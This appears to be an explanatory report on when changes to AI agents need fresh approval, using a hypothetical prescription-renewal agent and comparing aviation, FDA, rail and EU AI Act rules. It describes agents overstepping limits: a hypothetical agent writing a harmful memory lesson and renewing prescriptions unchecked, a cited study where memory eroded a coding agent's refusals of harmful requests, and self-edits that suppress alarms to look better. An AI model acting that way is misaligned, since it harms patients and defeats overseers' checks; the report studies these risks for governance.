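Suppose a patient taking amlodipine asks for a renewal and mentions swollen ankles, and the agent correctly passes the request to a clinician. The clinician phones the patient, learns that the swelling followed a long flight and has gone, and approves the renewal. The same thing happens with two other patients. The agent, which has no record of the phone calls, then writes in its memory that swollen ankles need not delay an amlodipine renewal.

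The next patient's swelling is a side effect of the medicine. The agent finds its note and renews the prescription without asking anyone. The dose and interval are correct, so the run-time monitor lets the prescription through. The supplier could prove that none of the model's weights had changed, but the agent now behaves differently from the one the clinic tested.

Memory is one of several ways an agent can change while its model stays frozen. Some agents also write "skills", reusable procedures or pieces of code that they call on in later tasks. Others revise their own instructions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by Shao, Ren and colleagues, uses the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent tries to improve itself. It examines changes to models, memory, tools and workflows.

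One experiment tested how a coding agent responded to requests for harmful software before and after it built up a memory of its earlier work. The agent used a large open model, Qwen3-Coder, whose weights stayed the same. It refused over 99 percent of the requests before it had the memory and about 54 percent afterwards. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful software rose from under 1 percent to about 21 percent.

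Nobody had planted malicious instructions in the memory. One plausible explanation is that a record of completed coding tasks gives an agent many examples of complying with requests and few of refusing them. The result concerns one agent and deliberately harmful requests, so the clinic cannot use it to estimate how often a bad note would lead to a wrong prescription. But it shows that an agent can lose a safety property its model had during testing, even if nobody retrains the model.

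Shao and colleagues also describe a customer-service agent that learns from its records to offer refunds too readily, because customers who get refunds give good ratings. The clinic's agent could learn a similar lesson from patients, who are usually happier to get a prescription than a question about their symptoms.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) suggests how such errors spread. In its experiments, when a new task resembled one in an agent's memory, the agent tended to give an answer similar to the stored one, even if the stored one was wrong. It could then store the new mistake as another example. Agents that added records selectively and deleted poor ones performed about 10 percentage points better on average than agents that kept everything. These results support controlling what enters memory, but a well-kept memory may still do more good than harm.

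To freeze its agent, the clinic would have to deal with each part of the configuration:

| Part | How the clinic can hold it still | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Use a numbered version that the supplier promises not to alter | The supplier may withdraw the version |
| Instructions | Store them where the agent cannot edit them | Staff may edit them without testing the result |
| Tools and skills | Fix their versions, and stop the agent from adding new ones | Another company may change a service behind a tool |
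| Permissions | Let only named staff change them | A tool may gain new functions under an old permission |
| Memory | Keep general lessons out of use until someone has tested them | Facts about individual patients, such as a preferred pharmacy |
| Data sources | Fix the format and the checks on new data | The contents, including newly discovered drug interactions |

The clinic should not freeze everything in the table. An agent that used last year's list of drug interactions would become more dangerous as doctors learned of new ones. Aviation makes a similar distinction between software and the data it reads. Airlines load new navigation data every 28 days, with checks on the data but without recertifying the navigation software.

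Memory needs a similar distinction. A note that one patient has changed pharmacy affects only that patient, and ordinary software can check that the pharmacy exists. The note about swollen ankles affects everyone who takes amlodipine. The clinic could let the agent save the first kind of note immediately and queue the second for a clinician to review.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that even a fixed model can produce different outputs from identical inputs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. If a frozen agent mishandled a particular message once in 50 attempts on average, a tester who tried it once would have a 98 percent chance of missing the problem. After 30 attempts, the chance of missing it would still be about 55 percent. Testers therefore still need to repeat their tests, but freezing lets them combine the results because every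 attempt comes from the same agent.

### What freezing costs

A frozen system keeps its known faults until someone releases a new version. Suppose the clinic's agent mishandles one request in 1,000, or two a day, because it misreads a phrase that patients use for a missed dose. It would make 84 more errors if the clinic waited six weeks for the supplier's next model, but six if the clinic could correct the instructions and test them in three days.

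An agent that learned in service might correct itself the same afternoon, but a faulty lesson could affect other requests just as quickly. If the note about swollen ankles changed the outcome of only 1 percent of requests, or 20 a day, it would affect ten times as many as the original fault. Immediate learning is safer only if the agent's lessons are usually right and someone can find the wrong ones quickly, and the experiments on memory give little reason to assume either.

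The clinic can often respond to a fault before it has a fix. As soon as it discovers the misread phrase, it can have the agent pass every message about missed doses to a clinician. This only reduces the agent's freedom, whereas a change that lets the agent handle more cases by itself can wait for tests. Each restriction adds to the clinicians' queue and delays some patients' medicine, but the clinic can usually estimate these effects in advance.

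Testing each version also takes a lot of time. If clinicians had to check 30,000 cases at three minutes each to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need 1,500 hours. They would have to repeat the work if the supplier released another model six weeks later. The FAA acknowledges that the need for assurance limits how often developers can update a learned system, and calls for assurance methods proportionate to the risk of each revision. Without such methods, developers may delay small improvements or combine them into a large release that is harder to test.

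Freezing also leaves people to adapt when conditions change. If a medicine runs short and hundreds of patients ask for substitutes, a frozen agent will handle the last request the same way it handled the first. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents learning from experience as a way for medical agents to cope with such changes, but calls it "an aspirational frontier rather than a solved capability". The paper envisages an agent that would improve itself within guardrails.

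For now, the clinic can get much of the benefit by letting the agent suggest lessons without using them. Each week, a clinician could read the queue, delete the note about swollen ankles and keep one that explains a common abbreviation. Testers would try the remaining notes on a copy of the agent, and the clinic would release them together as a numbered version. Known faults would last for days instead of weeks, and the clinic could go back to the previous version if the new notes caused trouble. The clinic would make about six releases between the supplier's updates, too many to treat each one as a new product.

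## Deciding which changes need a fresh approval

Authorities in aviation, medicine and rail give companies rules for deciding which changes a company can make and record by itself and which need new evidence or an outside review, so not every change is reviewed as a new product. The rules are all based on how much of the evidence behind the approval a change could undermine.

### How regulators sort changes

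eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, the US government's online text of its aviation rules, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can approve minor changes by a method the FAA has accepted, without sending in data first. For a major change, it must show that the change and every area it affects meet the safety requirements.

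The changed product rule determines which edition of those requirements applies. Aircraft types stay in production for decades while safety rules improve, so without this rule a manufacturer could avoid new requirements by repeatedly modifying an old design. Under the rule, the change and the areas it affects must meet the latest requirements. The FAA allows exceptions, mainly for changes that are not "significant". A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Converting a land plane to operate from water is an example. If most of the earlier evidence no longer applies, the manufacturer needs a new certificate.

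Small changes can add up. Suppose a manufacturer has made an aircraft 4 percent heavier, then another 3 percent, and now proposes a further 5 percent. Under the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), the manufacturer must assess the combined increase of about 12 percent, unless it has brought the aircraft up to newer requirements in the meantime.

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer must submit again if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or greatly alters its intended use. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only returns the device to its approved specification,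 usually needs no submission. Otherwise, a submission is likely to be needed if the change creates a risk of serious harm that the approved device does not already control, requires a new safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance, even for the better.

In two of the FDA's examples, a laboratory analyser mixes new records with old ones. In one, the cause is a coding error, and correcting it restores the approved design, so the manufacturer only has to document the correction. In the other, the written requirement was wrong. The manufacturer has to change the specification as well as the code, so it must go on to the questions about risk.

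Manufacturers often cannot estimate how likely a software fault is, because such faults don't develop at random like wear in a part. When they can't, the FDA advises them to judge the risk by severity alone. If they assess that a change could significantly affect safety, they must submit it to the FDA even if it passes every routine test.

European railways apply a broader test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers operational and organisational changes as well as technical ones. The company making a change that affects safety uses expert judgment to decide whether it is significant, based on six criteria:

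- the worst credible result of a failure
- how new the change is, to the industry and to the company
- how complex it is
- whether the company could monitor it and intervene
- whether the company could reverse it
- what it adds up to with other recent changes that nobody judged significant

The regulation does not assign weights to these criteria. A significant change needs a full risk assessment, which an independent body then examines. For any other change, the company only has to record its reasons.

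After a "substantial modification" to a system it classes as high-risk, the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended use. If another company makes such a change, it takes on the provider's duties.

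*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes ordinary cases in which it is unclear whether a change needs a fresh approval. A vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool and significantly change the tool's accuracy. An employer might lower the tool's cut-off score, which can alter the risk without any change to code or training data. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to decide such cases.

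The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also lists medical devices among the products with AI inside them, for which Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028. The 2028 date would apply to the clinic's agent if it counted as a medical device that needed an outside assessment.

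| Rule | What makes a change serious | Who judges it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US changed product rule | New configuration or construction, or certification assumptions that no longer hold | The manufacturer proposes, the FAA decides | Affected areas must generally meet the latest requirements |
| FDA software test | A possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer | A new submission |
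| European rail regulation | Expert judgment on six criteria | The company making the change | Full risk assessment and independent review |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned effect on compliance, or a new intended use | The provider, or whoever modifies the system | A new conformity assessment |

### Tracing a change to its effects

Applying any of these rules requires knowing what the change affects. Engineers find this out through change impact analysis, in which they identify the requirements, hazards and tests that a proposed change affects, then repeat that part of the earlier work. The affected area can include parts that nobody altered. In one of the FAA's examples, a manufacturer adds a fuel tank and a unit that conditions the fuel. The existing tanks stay the same, but fuel now moves between tanks differently and the gauges have to measure it differently, so the whole fuel system may need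 fresh analysis.

Suppose the clinic wants to give patients with stable conditions 56 days of medicine at a time instead of 28. Clinicians change the quantity in the record, and the agent issues that amount. An analyst then checks the operating-domain statement and the clinic's other limits to see which depended on the old quantity.

| Existing limit | Effect of a 56-day supply | What the clinic must do |
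|---|---|---|
| A repeat no earlier than 21 days after the last supply | A patient could collect more with 35 days of tablets left | Change the interval to 49 days and test it again |
| A blood test from the past 12 weeks for blood thinners | The test could be 140 days old when the tablets run out, up from 112 | Ask clinicians whether this is safe, or exclude blood thinners |
| At most 13 supplies a year | The limit would allow almost two years of medicine | Count days of medicine instead of supplies, and test the new limit |
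| Patients aged 18 or over | None | Keep the earlier test results |

The clinic would also test what happens when a patient moves from one quantity to the other. It could reuse its earlier results on how the agent interprets messages, as long as the model and its instructions hadn't changed. The analysis depends on a written record of which limit rests on which assumption. Without that record, the analyst might see only that the quantity had changed from 28 to 56.

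### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX as a change to the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines further forward on the wing, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep, high-speed turns. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

At first, MCAS could act only if both the angle at which the wing met the air and the force of the turn were high. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights showed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions. It dropped the turning-force requirement and allowed movements of up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS, and the software could act again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it.

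Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. That classification allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed. The panel also found that Boeing had not adequately rechecked its assumptions or identified the extra work that the new design could create for pilots. The FAA had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing employees. In 2020, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the expansion of MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the expansion, but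 key certification engineers said they did not.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests behind the "major" classification had reproduced the unwanted tail movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. That fault also makes the control column shake and triggers speed and altitude warnings, so the test pilots had faced a much simpler emergency than a real crew would. A US House committee later reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had described the result as catastrophic.

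In October 2018, false readings from one sensor led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, MCAS again acted on a false reading, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. The United States grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

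The international panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It concluded that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects, interactions between systems or how pilots behave. It recommended that authorities evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft. Better use of the existing methods would also have helped, because the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees was known and engineers could have traced it back to the hazard analysis.

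### Six changes to the clinic's agent

None of these rules was written for an agent that renews prescriptions, but applying them as if they were shows where they help.

| Change | US aviation rules | FDA test | Rail criteria | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model version | Major, since nobody can show that the effect is negligible | Submission likely | Probably significant, especially if the clinic cannot go back | Depends on effects that only tests can reveal |
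| The clinic edits an instruction so that the agent understands a phrase for a missed dose | Minor if other behaviour stays the same | Record only, if it just restores the approved behaviour | Probably not significant | Probably not substantial |
| The agent gains a tool for booking blood tests | Major | Submission if it adds a serious risk that existing checks do not control | Depends on how well the clinic can monitor it | Substantial if it affects compliance in an unplanned way |
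| The agent gains permission to alter doses | Significant | Submission | Significant | Substantial |
| The agent accumulates six weeks of notes | Assess the total | Compare with the last approved version | Assess the total | Exempt only within limits assessed in advance |
| The agent begins to serve children | Significant | Submission likely | Significant | Probably substantial |

The rules work best for the dose permission and the new patient group, because the clinic can compare both with its written limits. Serving children might require changing only one number in the harness, but tests on adults give little evidence that the agent is ready for them, because children's doses often depend on weight and a parent usually writes the message. The FDA covers new uses in a companion guide, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). The AI Act is less clear about expanding a system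 within one broad use. Schnurr considers a recruitment tool that an employer extends from entry-level jobs to every job it advertises, and concludes that the Commission needs to clarify such cases.

Run-time checks can reduce the need for new approvals. With the blood-test tool, the agent might mistake an appointment for a result and try to issue a blood thinner. The clinic's monitor would stop it, because the monitor checks the record for an actual result. Under the FDA's test, a new risk that existing safeguards already control does not by itself require a submission. The monitor cannot control the risk that a new model will overlook a patient's swollen ankles, so this risk could still require a submission.

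Changes to an agent's accumulated memory are the easiest to overlook. Suppose each weekly release of notes alters the outcome of 0.5 percent of requests, or ten a day. Each release looks minor when the clinic compares it with the previous one, but after six weeks they could together affect 60 requests a day. The clinic can catch this by comparing each release with the version it last approved, as the FDA advises for devices. But if the agent writes notes and uses them without review, no one proposes a change that would prompt the clinic to apply the rules.

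### When nobody can trace the effect

If the supplier announces that its next model writes better code and refuses fewer harmless requests, the clinic cannot tell from this whether the new version will still pass on a message about swollen ankles. An engineer who adds a fuel tank can follow the pipes to see what else it affects. But in a neural network, the same weights contribute to many tasks, so engineers generally cannot identify a part of the agent's behaviour that an update won't affect. Language models are an extreme case of a problem the FDA warns about even in conventional software, where changes are more likely to have unintended effects if the code lacks clear boundaries between its parts.

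Engineers normally use impact analysis to decide which tests to repeat. Here, the clinic has to run the tests to find out what the update affected. If it assumes that everything may have changed, it has to repeat the 1,500 hours of checking every six weeks, which is full-time work for more than six clinicians. It would be guessing if it assumed that prescriptions were unaffected because the supplier did not mention them.

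Small differences between the rules have large consequences. The FDA's rule covers any change that could significantly affect safety, and nobody can rule this out for a new model, so almost every update would need a submission. The AI Act's definition depends on whether the change actually affects compliance, so a provider that tested very little might find no reason for a new assessment.

The size of a change is a poor measure of its effect. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) point out that the AI Act does not technically distinguish fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) from other modifications. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models use a threshold of one third of the computing power used in the original training. Critics cited in the paper argue that this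 threshold may miss edits that need little computing power but substantially alter a model's behaviour.

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, argues that banks should let self-improving agents change only their harness. People can read, test and reverse each harness edit and record the reason for it, which they can't do for individual changes to a model's weights. Akhtyamov tested this idea on a simulated lender that screens customers under rules that have changed. A program proposed edits, and a gate admitted only those that clearly reduced one kind of error on past cases and made at most 0.5 percent of the previously correct answers wrong. The gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none increased errors on a separate set of cases.

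The system admitted 309 harmful edits when it used a weaker gate that counted only the errors visible to staff. Staff reviewed every alarm but only 5 percent of the customers the system had cleared, so an edit that suppressed alarms looked like an improvement. The clinic has the same problem, because its clinicians see every request the agent passes to them but few of those it renews. The simulated agent followed a fixed rule with random errors added, so the experiment supports the design of the gate but does not show how well it would work with a language model.

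An edit can be easy to read and still have effects that nobody could predict from reading it. If the clinic added "Keep replies short" to the agent's instructions, the agent might stop asking patients about new symptoms. Akhtyamov also acknowledges that a record of harness edits does not protect an institution when a supplier changes the underlying model.

A change to one supplier's system can also affect another supplier's. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's supplier recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system is still set up for the old scores and may now miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. Each supplier could correctly conclude that it had made no substantial modification.

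On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators revised their main guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Akhtyamov reports that the new text excludes generative and agentic AI. A US bank therefore cannot rely on it to decide when a change to an agent needs fresh validation.

### Updates that users cannot follow

A change that needs no new approval can still mislead the people who use the system. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine what happens when users cannot understand why an updated system gives a different output for the same input. People learn from experience when to trust a system and where it tends to fail, and an update may make that knowledge out of date.

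Suppose the clinic's doctors have learned that the agent passes on every message about swelling, so when it renews a patient's amlodipine, they assume the patient reported none. A new model version then starts treating mild swelling as harmless and renews the prescription without passing on the patient's message. The doctors still assume the patient reported no swelling, and one of them decides not to ask about the patient's ankles at the next appointment.

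Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the AI Act cannot solve this problem alone, because many changes it permits without a new assessment still alter how people should use a system. They reject telling users about every change, which would overwhelm them; telling them nothing, which would leave them relying on outdated knowledge; and stopping updates, which would let the system fall behind changing conditions. Instead, they propose thresholds for deciding which users to tell about a change, based on whether it matters to their work.

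They make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often updates mislead users, but the argument gives the clinic a way to judge a supplier's announcement. "Improved handling of symptoms" would not help the doctors, but if they read "the agent now renews amlodipine for patients who report mild swelling", they would know to start asking. The supplier probably wouldn't know this about one clinic's agent, so the clinic would have to find out by giving the old and new versions the same messages.

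## Approving planned changes in advance

A manufacturer that already knows how it wants to improve a product can ask the regulator to approve the change at the same time as the product. It submits a plan that describes the change and lists the tests the new version must pass. Medical device regulators call this a predetermined change control plan. When the manufacturer later makes the change, it runs the tests and keeps the results. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it to patients without another review.

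### The law and the guidance

The FDA first described such plans in a 2019 discussion paper, according to Healthcare Dive. The agency accepted some before any law mentioned them, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In December 2022, Congress gave the practice a legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer now needs no new submission for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes, require labels needed to use the device safely as it changes, and require notice if the device stops working as intended under the plan. Section 515C covers all kinds of devices, as Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) of the FDA explained in a webinar, and using it is optional.

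The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a plan for a device that uses AI. The agency issued a new version in August 2025 that keeps the plan's three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. It still recommends that manufacturers tell users on the label that the device has a plan, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The new version also keeps the decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Unlike section 515C, which is law, both versions are only recommendations.

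A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a submission, and the changed device must stay within its intended use. Section 515C also stops changes made under a plan from lowering the standard for other products. If a manufacturer's 510(k) submission compares its device with an older one that has a plan, it must use the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes made under the plan. A later version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a separate submission.

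Other countries are considering similar rules. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It recommends that plans have the same three parts as the FDA's and stay within the device's original intended use, but it applies only to software. A manufacturer that sells in several countries may still need separate approvals, because some regulators do not accept such plans.

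### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a few changes, each specific enough to test, and gives three types that may qualify. A manufacturer might retrain a model on new data to make it more accurate, let it accept images from additional cameras, or improve it for a group of patients already covered by its approved use but scarce in the original data. The description also states how often updates will happen, whether software or a person will implement them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

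The modification protocol sets out the work that the manufacturer must do for each change. It has four components:

| Component | What the manufacturer settles in advance | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Where new data will come from, how experts will decide the correct answer for each case, and how test cases will stay hidden from developers | Developers tune the model to the cases that are supposed to test it |
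| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, what triggers retraining, and how to limit overfitting | The model memorises its new data, or a part changes that nobody planned to test |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, numerical pass marks and statistical tests | Developers choose a flattering measure after seeing the results |
| Update procedures | How the new version reaches users, what they learn about it, how the manufacturer monitors it, and when to go back | Users rely on what they knew about the old version |

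A table in the plan lists the methods that apply to each change, so a reviewer can check that every change has a test. During performance evaluation, the manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent previous version, so that small losses in performance cannot build up unnoticed.

If a new version misses its pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that change. It may rerun the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan. Without this restriction, a developer could keep testing slightly different versions until one passed by luck. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will prevent bias if it reuses test data, since developers learn something about the data from every result.

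The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of carrying out the plan. It has five tasks:

1. Compare the device with each change made alone to the device with no changes.
2. Discuss the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias.
3. Explain how the tests in the protocol will keep the device safe and effective.
4. Explain how making one change affects another.
5. Describe the combined effect of all the changes.

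The last two tasks address the problem of combined effects that investigators found in the 737 MAX's certification. They can only cover combinations of planned changes, so a manufacturer that also makes small changes outside the plan has to consider how those interact with the planned ones.

### A change that fits and one that does not

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) must not fall below the original's by more than a fixed margin.

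The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original model detects exactly 90 percent of episodes and the margin is 2 points, which puts the limit at 88 percent. A retrained model detects 895 of 1,000 episodes in the test data, or 89.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 87.6 to 91.4 percent, so the true sensitivity could be below the limit. If the model detected 1,790 of 2,000 episodes, its score would be the same, but the interval would start at about 88.2 percent and the model would pass. The plan therefore has to set the size of the test as well as the pass mark.

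In the FDA's example, the retrained model passes, so the manufacturer updates the label, tells users about the new performance, records the change and releases the model without a submission.

In a second version of the story, the manufacturer retrains the model in the same way and finds that the model can also predict instability before it starts. Sensitivity and false alarms are no worse than before. The manufacturer wants to advertise the new ability, but its plan contains no method for testing predictions of a future state. The manufacturer therefore needs a new submission, even though the ability came from retraining that the plan allowed.

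A change that appears in the plan can still need a submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol for testing it. In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a particular group of patients, as planned, but has to establish the correct answers for the test by a different method from the one in its protocol. The pass mark now applies to a different measurement, so the FDA's earlier agreement no longer covers the result.

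A manufacturer that does not or cannot follow its plan has committed what the FDA calls a deviation. A device changed this way would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law. Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and the FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop the sales. A manufacturer can skip a planned change, or send the FDA a submission for it anyway, without deviating from the plan. Revising the plan itself generally requires a new submission, because weakening a test in the plan could be as dangerous as making the model worse.

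### Devices that update themselves

Unlike European aviation rules, the FDA's guidance allows for learning in service. A plan may let software make changes automatically, and updates may range from yearly to continuous. The FDA says it will consider such plans, but it treats them as more complex, recommends clear limits on what may change, and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with the agency first. When the 2024 guidance came out, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were still "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use.

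The FDA also recommends that public summaries of a device describe the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks. Outsiders need this information to judge how much freedom the agency has granted. But audits cited by Afdideh and colleagues found that submissions to the FDA persistently lacked technical details needed to assess how reliable a model is and how it changes. A user may therefore know that a device has a plan but not what the next update could do.

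### The European exemption

The EU AI Act has a shorter provision with a similar purpose. Akhtyamov explains that, under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes to systems that do not learn in service.

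| | FDA plan | EU AI Act exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Medical devices | High-risk AI systems |
| Where the changes appear | A separate plan in the submission | The technical documentation |
| Who accepts them in advance | The FDA | Whoever carries out the conformity assessment |
| Effect | No new submission | No new conformity assessment |

For some high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. It can then plan a change, judge the plan adequate and make the change without outside approval. Authorities can still inspect the documentation later, but by then customers may have used the changed system for months. The exemption also comes without detailed advice on tests like the FDA's, so a provider has more freedom but can be less sure that an authority will accept its plan.

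### Planning for edits that nobody has written yet

A planned change can be a set of possible edits instead of one particular edit. Akhtyamov's proposal for banks keeps the model fixed and allows changes only to the harness. It defines a set of possible edits and a test that each must pass. A bank could put both in its technical documentation and argue that every edit in the set that passes the test was determined in advance.

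Akhtyamov tried this in a simulation of customer screening. The bank flags a customer if a name search turns up certain information and the customer owns at least 25 percent of a company. When the rule changes, for example to an ownership threshold of 40 percent, the agent starts raising too many alarms. A program can then alter one setting at a time and, if that fails repeatedly, replace the whole check with another from a fixed library.

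The admission test compares the current harness with the proposed one on past cases. Suppose the problem is false alarms, and *n* past customers should have passed. Let *b* be the number of false alarms that the edit removes and *c* the number that it adds. The improvement is

*g* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*,

with an estimated variance of

*V* = (*b* + *c*)/*n*² − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*³.

The edit passes the gate only if *g* − 1.96√*V* is above zero, which means the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The edit must also turn no more than 0.5 percent of previously correct answers into errors, counting both missed customers and false alarms.

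In one run, the program proposed that the agent stop flagging people with a formal designation, such as a place on a sanctions list. Among 4,561 customers who should have passed, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4. The improvement was 6.2 percent, with a confidence interval from 5.5 to 6.9, so the edit easily met the first condition. But it also made 864 of 6,696 previously correct answers wrong, mostly by clearing people the bank should have flagged. This was 12.9 percent, about 26 times the limit, so the gate rejected the edit. In one group of simulations, agents with the gate ended up missing 1.8 percent of the customers they should have flagged. Agents with a weaker gate, which checked only errors visible to staff, missed 79.7 percent on average.

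The experiment also shows that a strict test can block good changes. When Akhtyamov left the past cases labelled under the old rule, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times, because the old labels marked a correct repair as a mistake. Someone had to write out the new rule and relabel the cases before the agent could adapt. The clinic would face the same problem if it moved to 56-day supplies, because an early repeat that was correct under the old interval would become an error.

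The other problem was the 0.5 percent limit. In the hardest setting, the gate blocked the correct repair in half the runs, because the repair changed so many answers that random errors alone pushed it over the limit. With a 1 percent limit, every run succeeded and the gate still admitted no harmful edits. A bank that had written the 0.5 percent limit into an approved plan might have needed a new approval to raise it.

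All this evidence comes from a simulation without a language model, and Akhtyamov had put the correct replacement in the library. The search for harmful edits found none, but Akhtyamov calls this a weak test because its cases closely resembled those the gate used. A language model could propose free-text edits, such as "be more careful with wealthy customers", whose effects would be much harder to bound than those of a new threshold. No supervisor has reviewed the design.

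### A plan for the prescription agent

To write a plan, the clinic first has to describe each change precisely, and common terms are a poor guide. "Fine-tuning", for example, may mean adjusting all of a model's weights, adjusting some of them, or training a small add-on while the original stays fixed. A plan that allowed "fine-tuning" would leave it unclear which of these the regulator had approved. Afdideh and colleagues classify 48 ways of adapting a trained model by six properties. The clinic could use them to compare a note explaining patients' wording with the supplier's next model:

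| Property | A new note | The supplier's next model |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what changes? | Text that the model reads with each request | The model's weights, perhaps by several methods |
| Goal: why? | To correct a known misunderstanding | To improve many tasks, most of them unrelated to prescriptions |
| Data: what does the change need? | Messages that the agent misread, with clinicians' corrections | Data that the supplier may not disclose |
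| Persistence: how long does it last? | Until the clinic deletes the note | Until the next update, in six weeks |
| Scope: how much of the model changes? | None of it | Possibly all of it |
| Model type | Large language model | Large language model |

The classification does not determine whether a change needs approval. It also leaves out controls around the model, such as output filters and human review, so the clinic would have to describe changes to its run-time monitor separately.

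Suppose the agent counts as a medical device and the clinic as its manufacturer. A short plan could permit two changes, with pass marks that the clinic sets before it makes either of them:

| | New notes on patients' wording | Requests from the clinic's phone app |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | Up to 20 notes per release, each explaining a word or abbreviation. No note may say whether a symptom matters or alter a dose or interval | The agent accepts messages typed in the app as well as on the website |
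| Reason | The agent misreads some common phrases | Many patients prefer the app |
| Test messages | 500 that contain the phrases, 3,000 that need a clinician, and 1,000 ordinary requests | 3,000 from the app that need a clinician, and 1,000 ordinary requests from the app |
| Pass marks | Significantly fewer misread phrases, all 3,000 passed to a clinician, and at most 1 percentage point more ordinary requests referred than by the approved version | All 3,000 passed to a clinician, and at most 1 percentage point more ordinary requests referred than from the website |
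| Release | A clinician signs off, doctors receive a list of the new notes, and the clinic keeps the previous version ready | The app opens to 5 percent of patients for two weeks, then to everyone if clinicians find no missed symptoms |

The plan excludes replacing the model. Notes and app messages could interact, because people abbreviate more on a phone. The impact assessment would therefore require the clinic to test the notes on app messages after making both changes.

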